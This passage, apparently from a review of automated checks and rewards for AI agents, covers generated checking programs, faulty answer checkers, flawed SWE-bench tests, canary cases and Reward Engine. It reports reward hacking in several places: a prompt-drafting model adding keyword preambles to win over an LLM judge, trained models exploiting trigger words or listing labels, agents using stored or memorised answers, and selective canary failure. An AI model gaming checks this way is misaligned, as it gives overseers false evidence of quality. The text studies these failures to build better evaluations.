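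A loop should keep the original free-text answer as well as the converted one, because conversion can introduce errors. It should also use the same format for both versions of an agent. If the incumbent answers in JSON and the candidate in free text, the candidate may score several points higher because of the format alone.

### Programs that write the checks

Someone has to write a checking program for each new kind of task, which is slow. *Veritas* describes a system of the same name in which a coding agent writes the program. The agent receives the task description and the starting environment, but no reference solution or attempts at the task. Its program examines what an attempt leaves behind, such as the final files or the database, and returns pass, fail or no verdict.

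Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- A list of the evidence that the program will be able to read. Where both the final state and the conversation bear on a requirement, the final state decides.
- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, for requirements that the task description leaves out.
- Nine principles for writing checks. One of them is to use the loosest comparison that still separates right answers from wrong ones.

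Veritas then tests the finished program. If the program crashes or passes an attempt known to be wrong, such as an untouched starting environment, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

In one scientific task, an AI agent had to write software that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files contained a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. A checking program written without Veritas's additions tested only whether each answer was a point on the plate, so it passed the placeholder. Veritas's program simulated damage at three known points and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the true location, a test the placeholder failed.

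The rule library mattered in an airline task, where a customer wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, looked at past bookings in her fare class, saw that none included bags, and wrote a program that required zero bags. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a rule that linked the allowance to membership level and correctly required one bag.

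The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the programs' verdicts with those of the official checks in four benchmarks, using only tasks whose checks had passed an audit. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with each missing verdict counted as an error. All the coding agents ran on the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven other coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 0.787 | 0.726 |
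| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.548 | 0.474 |

These leads are small for results from single runs. Two runs of plain Claude Code on tau2-bench differed by 0.083, more than Veritas's lead there. The evidence that the additions help is stronger, because OpenCode, the coding agent that Veritas builds on, scored only 0.563 on tau2-bench without them. But the advantage depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding agent beat Veritas on all three benchmarks for which the paper reports results.

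Missing verdicts strongly affected the rankings. On Terminal-Bench, the programs written by a coding agent called pi had the highest kappa, 0.671, on the attempts they judged. But they gave no verdict on 67 of 189 attempts, and counting those as errors cut their kappa to 0.048. A team choosing an evaluator would need both numbers, since a program that often fails to run needs a different repair from one that runs but judges badly.

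Giving the agent more information also made its checks worse when it lacked the writing principles. Without them, Veritas's kappa on tau2-bench fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode's, because the agent added requirements that correct attempts didn't meet.

Even the full system was too strict. On Terminal-Bench, its programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of untouched environments and 89% of the incomplete or damaged solutions that the official checks also rejected. Strictness is often useful in a loop that can retry, but only if a later correct attempt has a fair chance of passing. Each task has only one checking program, so if that program requires something the task doesn't, every correct attempt may fail.

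A protein task shows how hard it is to write a program that accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Two other coding agents guessed the answer and wrote programs that required it, so those programs rejected the reference solution. Veritas's programs accepted the reference solution, but they checked mainly the format and whether each listed position held the right kind of amino acid. They would probably also have accepted a complete list of plausible but wrong positions, which the test didn't include because every wrong attempt had a missing or damaged answer file.

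The researchers built most of the attempts themselves, for example by removing a step from a correct solution, and real agents' mistakes may be harder to detect. Some of the airline rules also came from other tasks in tau2-bench, and a team with a new kind of task wouldn't have that advantage. The researchers have not yet used the generated programs in a self-improvement loop, so it is unclear whether better agreement with official checks leads to better agents. A team that wants to try one of these programs can first run it on a few attempts already known to be right or wrong, including some correct attempts that differ from the reference solution.

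## Fixed checks that reward the wrong thing

A program that compares an agent's answer with a stored key gives the same answer the same score every time, but it measures a proxy for what people want. Passing a test suite is a proxy for working code, and word overlap is a proxy for a correct quotation. Where the proxy differs from the goal, the program makes the same mistake on every run.

Gupta and Joshi cite a paper that calls exact matching unhackable and a survey that argues a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*. They consider rewards based on observable results easier to audit than human preferences, but don't assume that these rewards are complete or safe from gaming.

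Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof solves the wrong problem. Gupta and Joshi review an audit that reported 4,833 possible faults in five collections of formal problems and proved 398 of them mechanically. The faults included trivial statements and statements that nobody could prove.

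### Why a loop finds a fixed error

When scoring errors have a recognisable trigger, a loop can learn to raise its score by producing that trigger, such as the confident openings that the judge scored more highly in the earlier training example. Random errors give the loop no such pattern to learn, so a lasting rise in its score requires more good outputs.

In experiments on decimal sums, Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker but stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the result.

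The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, perhaps because honest work earned more reward on average. A trick that ruins the answer but always earns the reward beats honest work at any success rate below 100%. If the trick earns the reward only half the time, honest work earns more once it succeeds more than half the time. Jitter is still a poor defence, since a judge that rewards the trick nine times in ten gives the model almost as much reason to use it as one that always does.

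### Overlapping words and favoured keywords

The overlap check in Wahi's system rejected correct but shortened quotations because their overlap fell below its threshold of 0.50. In the earlier example, a correct 18-word quotation from a 40-word highlighted passage failed. An agent could avoid such failures by quoting more. If the whole clause has 70 words, quoting all of it gives an overlap of 40/70, or 0.57, and passes. The whole clause passes whenever the reviewer highlighted at least half of it, so a loop could raise its score by telling the agent to quote entire clauses instead of only the relevant words.

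The obvious fix is to check only whether the quoted words lie inside the highlighted passage. That check accepts the 18-word quotation, but it also accepts a one-word quotation, which creates another loophole.

In another of Wahi's cases, the loop did find the loophole. An LLM judge compared the agent's reasons with the reviewer's and weighted certain stock terms heavily, so it behaved much like a keyword check. The drafting model changed the agent's prompt so that every reason began with a standard preamble full of those terms. The share of reasons the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding violations. Wahi found nothing in the earlier edits that showed the drafting model how the judge weighted those terms.

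These two percentages must come from different numbers of cases. Wahi's compliance suites have at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% has to be 3 of 13, and 80.0% has to be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. This makes the size of the jump uncertain, but the more important finding is that precision didn't change.

### A wrong label that deleted correct rules

Comparing a verdict with a label is about as repeatable as a check can be, but the label may be wrong. Wahi's loop deleted correct tax rules to match a wrong label produced by the program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels. The program labelled a clause as compliant whenever its record lacked a particular string, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. Like the parser that filled in a score of 3, it replaced missing information with a default that looked like a real judgment.

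If the suite had contained enough correctly labelled cases that depended on the tax rules, deleting those rules would have lowered the score and the loop would have undone the edit. A small suite often has only one or two cases for each rule, so one wrong label can determine whether the loop keeps the rule.

A program could have found many of these labels by listing every clause that was marked compliant but had a critical comment from the reviewer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that in training, too, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys.

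### Answer checkers that reject correct mathematics

Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, unlike lenient judges, which accept wrong ones. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with an LLM judge on a model's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. The checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. In one problem, the checker rejected a probability of 0.028672, which equals the 448/15625 in the answer key.

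In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often four checkers reject answers known to be correct. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore an error, and nobody has to judge it by hand.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
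| Text clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | The program crashed or could not read the answer (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows are two settings of the same Hugging Face program. They disagreed on 49.9% of pairs, so a loop has to keep the setting fixed.

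Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, so the four were not tested on exactly the same set. About 2,000 of the original answers were artificial. Without them, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures don't show how many of a particular model's correct answers a checker would reject.

Studies of real outputs also find that checkers reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested rule-based checkers on several datasets. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers accepted 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions, where answers take more varied forms. In *TinyV* (2025), 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Most of these errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

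In a loop, these rejections teach the agent to use whatever form the checker accepts. This can be harmless, as when a model learns to put its final answer in a box, but when Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. *TinyV* reduced the problem by having a small model recheck each rejection. This raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer, although Gupta and Joshi note that the small model's rate of false acceptances is unknown.

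One of Xin's checkers also accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. In a test on answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or above. The overall error rate of 16% does not show this difference.

A tolerance of this kind can stop a model from improving. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong sums that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it accepted nearly all the model's wrong answers. Almost every output then earned the same reward, which left little training signal to make the model more exact.

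### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the existing code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. Its patch must pass tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution, and these tests sometimes require more than the description asks for.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them:

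| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the description omits | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that uses another name fails |
| Tests cover extra features | 18.8% | The description covers one fault in a function, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and such problems are more likely to have bad tests. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, where it amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no fair attempt could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

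OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a review by engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Both looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so more may be broken. A separate check of the full set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

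The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 249 tasks are broken, only 66% of the benchmark is sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and others require a detail that a model has to guess or remember.

The earlier audit found evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes, which were apparently in its training data.

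A retry loop wastes its attempts on a test like this. Training can do more harm, because it rewards recalling or guessing the hidden detail. If eight patches all work but only one uses the required name, GRPO makes the other seven less likely.

### Tests that accept broken code

Weak tests accept wrong patches. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated search looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with repeated attempts, and for 18.4% with one attempt per task. Ordinary agents would probably produce such patches less often, because the search was repeatedly trying to find them.

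Training doesn't always exploit such gaps. In another study in the review, weak tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems. The share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 training steps.

One logic benchmark asked models to work out a general rule from examples, but its checker tested only whether the answer labeled those examples correctly. Trained models often listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on 74% of hard tasks. During training, the reward and the true quality of the answers began to diverge after about 250 steps.

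The difference may lie in how widely each trick works. A gap in one Python test suite usually helps with only one problem, so a model that finds it learns little it can use elsewhere. Listing labels, by contrast, earned rewards across the whole logic benchmark. If so, a loophole that works on many tasks is more dangerous than many small gaps, even if the gaps cause more false acceptances at first.

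Better checks can prevent some of these false rewards. In the Python study, checking 16 sampled programs per problem predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false acceptances. For the logic task, a stricter checker that tested the rule itself kept the reward close to true quality. But stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. When researchers asked an LLM to write stronger tests for software tasks, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

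### Impossible cases and held-out items

Wahi found by accident that a faulty test case can help expose agents that use stored answers. One of the 47 contract cases in a suite required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Agents that could access stored answers scored 100% on the suite, compared with a clean score of 68.1%. To get 100%, they had to pass the faulty case, which showed that something was wrong.

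Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries. A perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an audit before the loop can keep any change. Checking whether the agent passed the canary itself is safer, because an agent that copied most of the answers but failed one ordinary case would score below 100% and avoid the audit. The canary's required answer also has to be one that nobody would guess. If it is just a wrong yes/no verdict, an honest agent could trigger a false alarm by making a mistake.

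The loop also has to keep canaries out of the failures it sends to the diagnosing model. Otherwise, the model may try to fix them, for example by telling the agent to report every full stop. SWE-bench Verified contained similar cases by accident. Some of its tests were nearly impossible, so a model that passed them had probably seen the solution.

Canaries can't detect most of the other errors in this section. Neither the keyword preamble nor quoting an entire clause would have helped the agent pass an impossible case. Wahi also notes that an agent using an exploit selectively could fail the canary on purpose.

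Held-out cases help detect a different problem, overfitting of the agent's prompt to the cases used to improve it. On Wahi's largest suite, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases, so the close match could easily be luck, though Wahi considers it good evidence that the improvement was general. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi treats their results only as warnings of gross failure.

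A separate measure, such as the agent's precision in finding violations, can expose the keyword preamble, whereas scores from the same judge probably would not, even on a large held-out set.

Occasionally using a more trustworthy evaluator during training also helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a correct one. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the correct checker every ten steps let a stalled model keep improving. Preventing a complete collapse required a correct check every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

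### Testing a reward before freezing it

A team can also look for a check's errors before the loop starts to optimize against it. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, describe a system that does this for open-ended office work. Suppose an agent writes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92%, although the source data give 78%. A check that the file exists will pass the report, and an LLM judge may pass it too. Reward Engine would build a check that recalculates the rate and records both numbers. It works in four steps:

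1. Several models list the requirements from the task description and three initial attempts. Another model turns each requirement into a check, which may be a program or a judgment by a model based on specific evidence.
2. The system creates examples that should pass, examples with a planted error, and near misses. Other models label them without seeing the checks.
3. If a check disagrees with a label, the system drafts a repair. It accepts the repair only if this fixes at least one disagreement, breaks no earlier agreement and leaves no example undecided.
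4. The checks stay fixed while the agent revises its work and the system chooses the best version. Any further repairs wait until the next round.

Freezing the checks ensures that a higher score within a round comes from a change in the output rather than an easier check. Feng and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks that have their own official graders:

| | WorkBuddy Bench Office | Claw-Eval |
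|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 104 |
| Pairs of outputs whose official order the checks did not reverse | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Success on all three runs: original agent | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| Same, when the system chose the output | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Same, when it always used the revised output | 56.0% | 87.5% |

The agreement figures are probably somewhat too high. A tie counts as agreement, so checks that rated every output the same would score 100%. The system may also have seen some of these outputs while building its checks, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the checks judge new work.

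Always using the revised output gave more consistent success than letting the system choose, so the checks' feedback seems to explain the improved consistency. However, letting the system choose gave a higher average score. The chosen outputs scored 2.0 points higher than the original agent's on Claw-Eval, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.2. The gain on WorkBuddy was 1.2 points, and its interval included zero. Reward Engine also uses many more model calls, and Feng and colleagues don't compare it with the original agent with equal compute, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

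The repair rule protects labels whether or not they are correct. If the labelling models had made the same mistake as Wahi's data-loading program, and the checks agreed with the wrong label, the system would reject any repair that contradicted that label. Feng and colleagues did not measure how often the labels were right. They acknowledge that an agent can still exploit a frozen check. They also haven't used the checks for reinforcement learning, where thousands of updates would put much more optimization pressure on them than a few revisions do.
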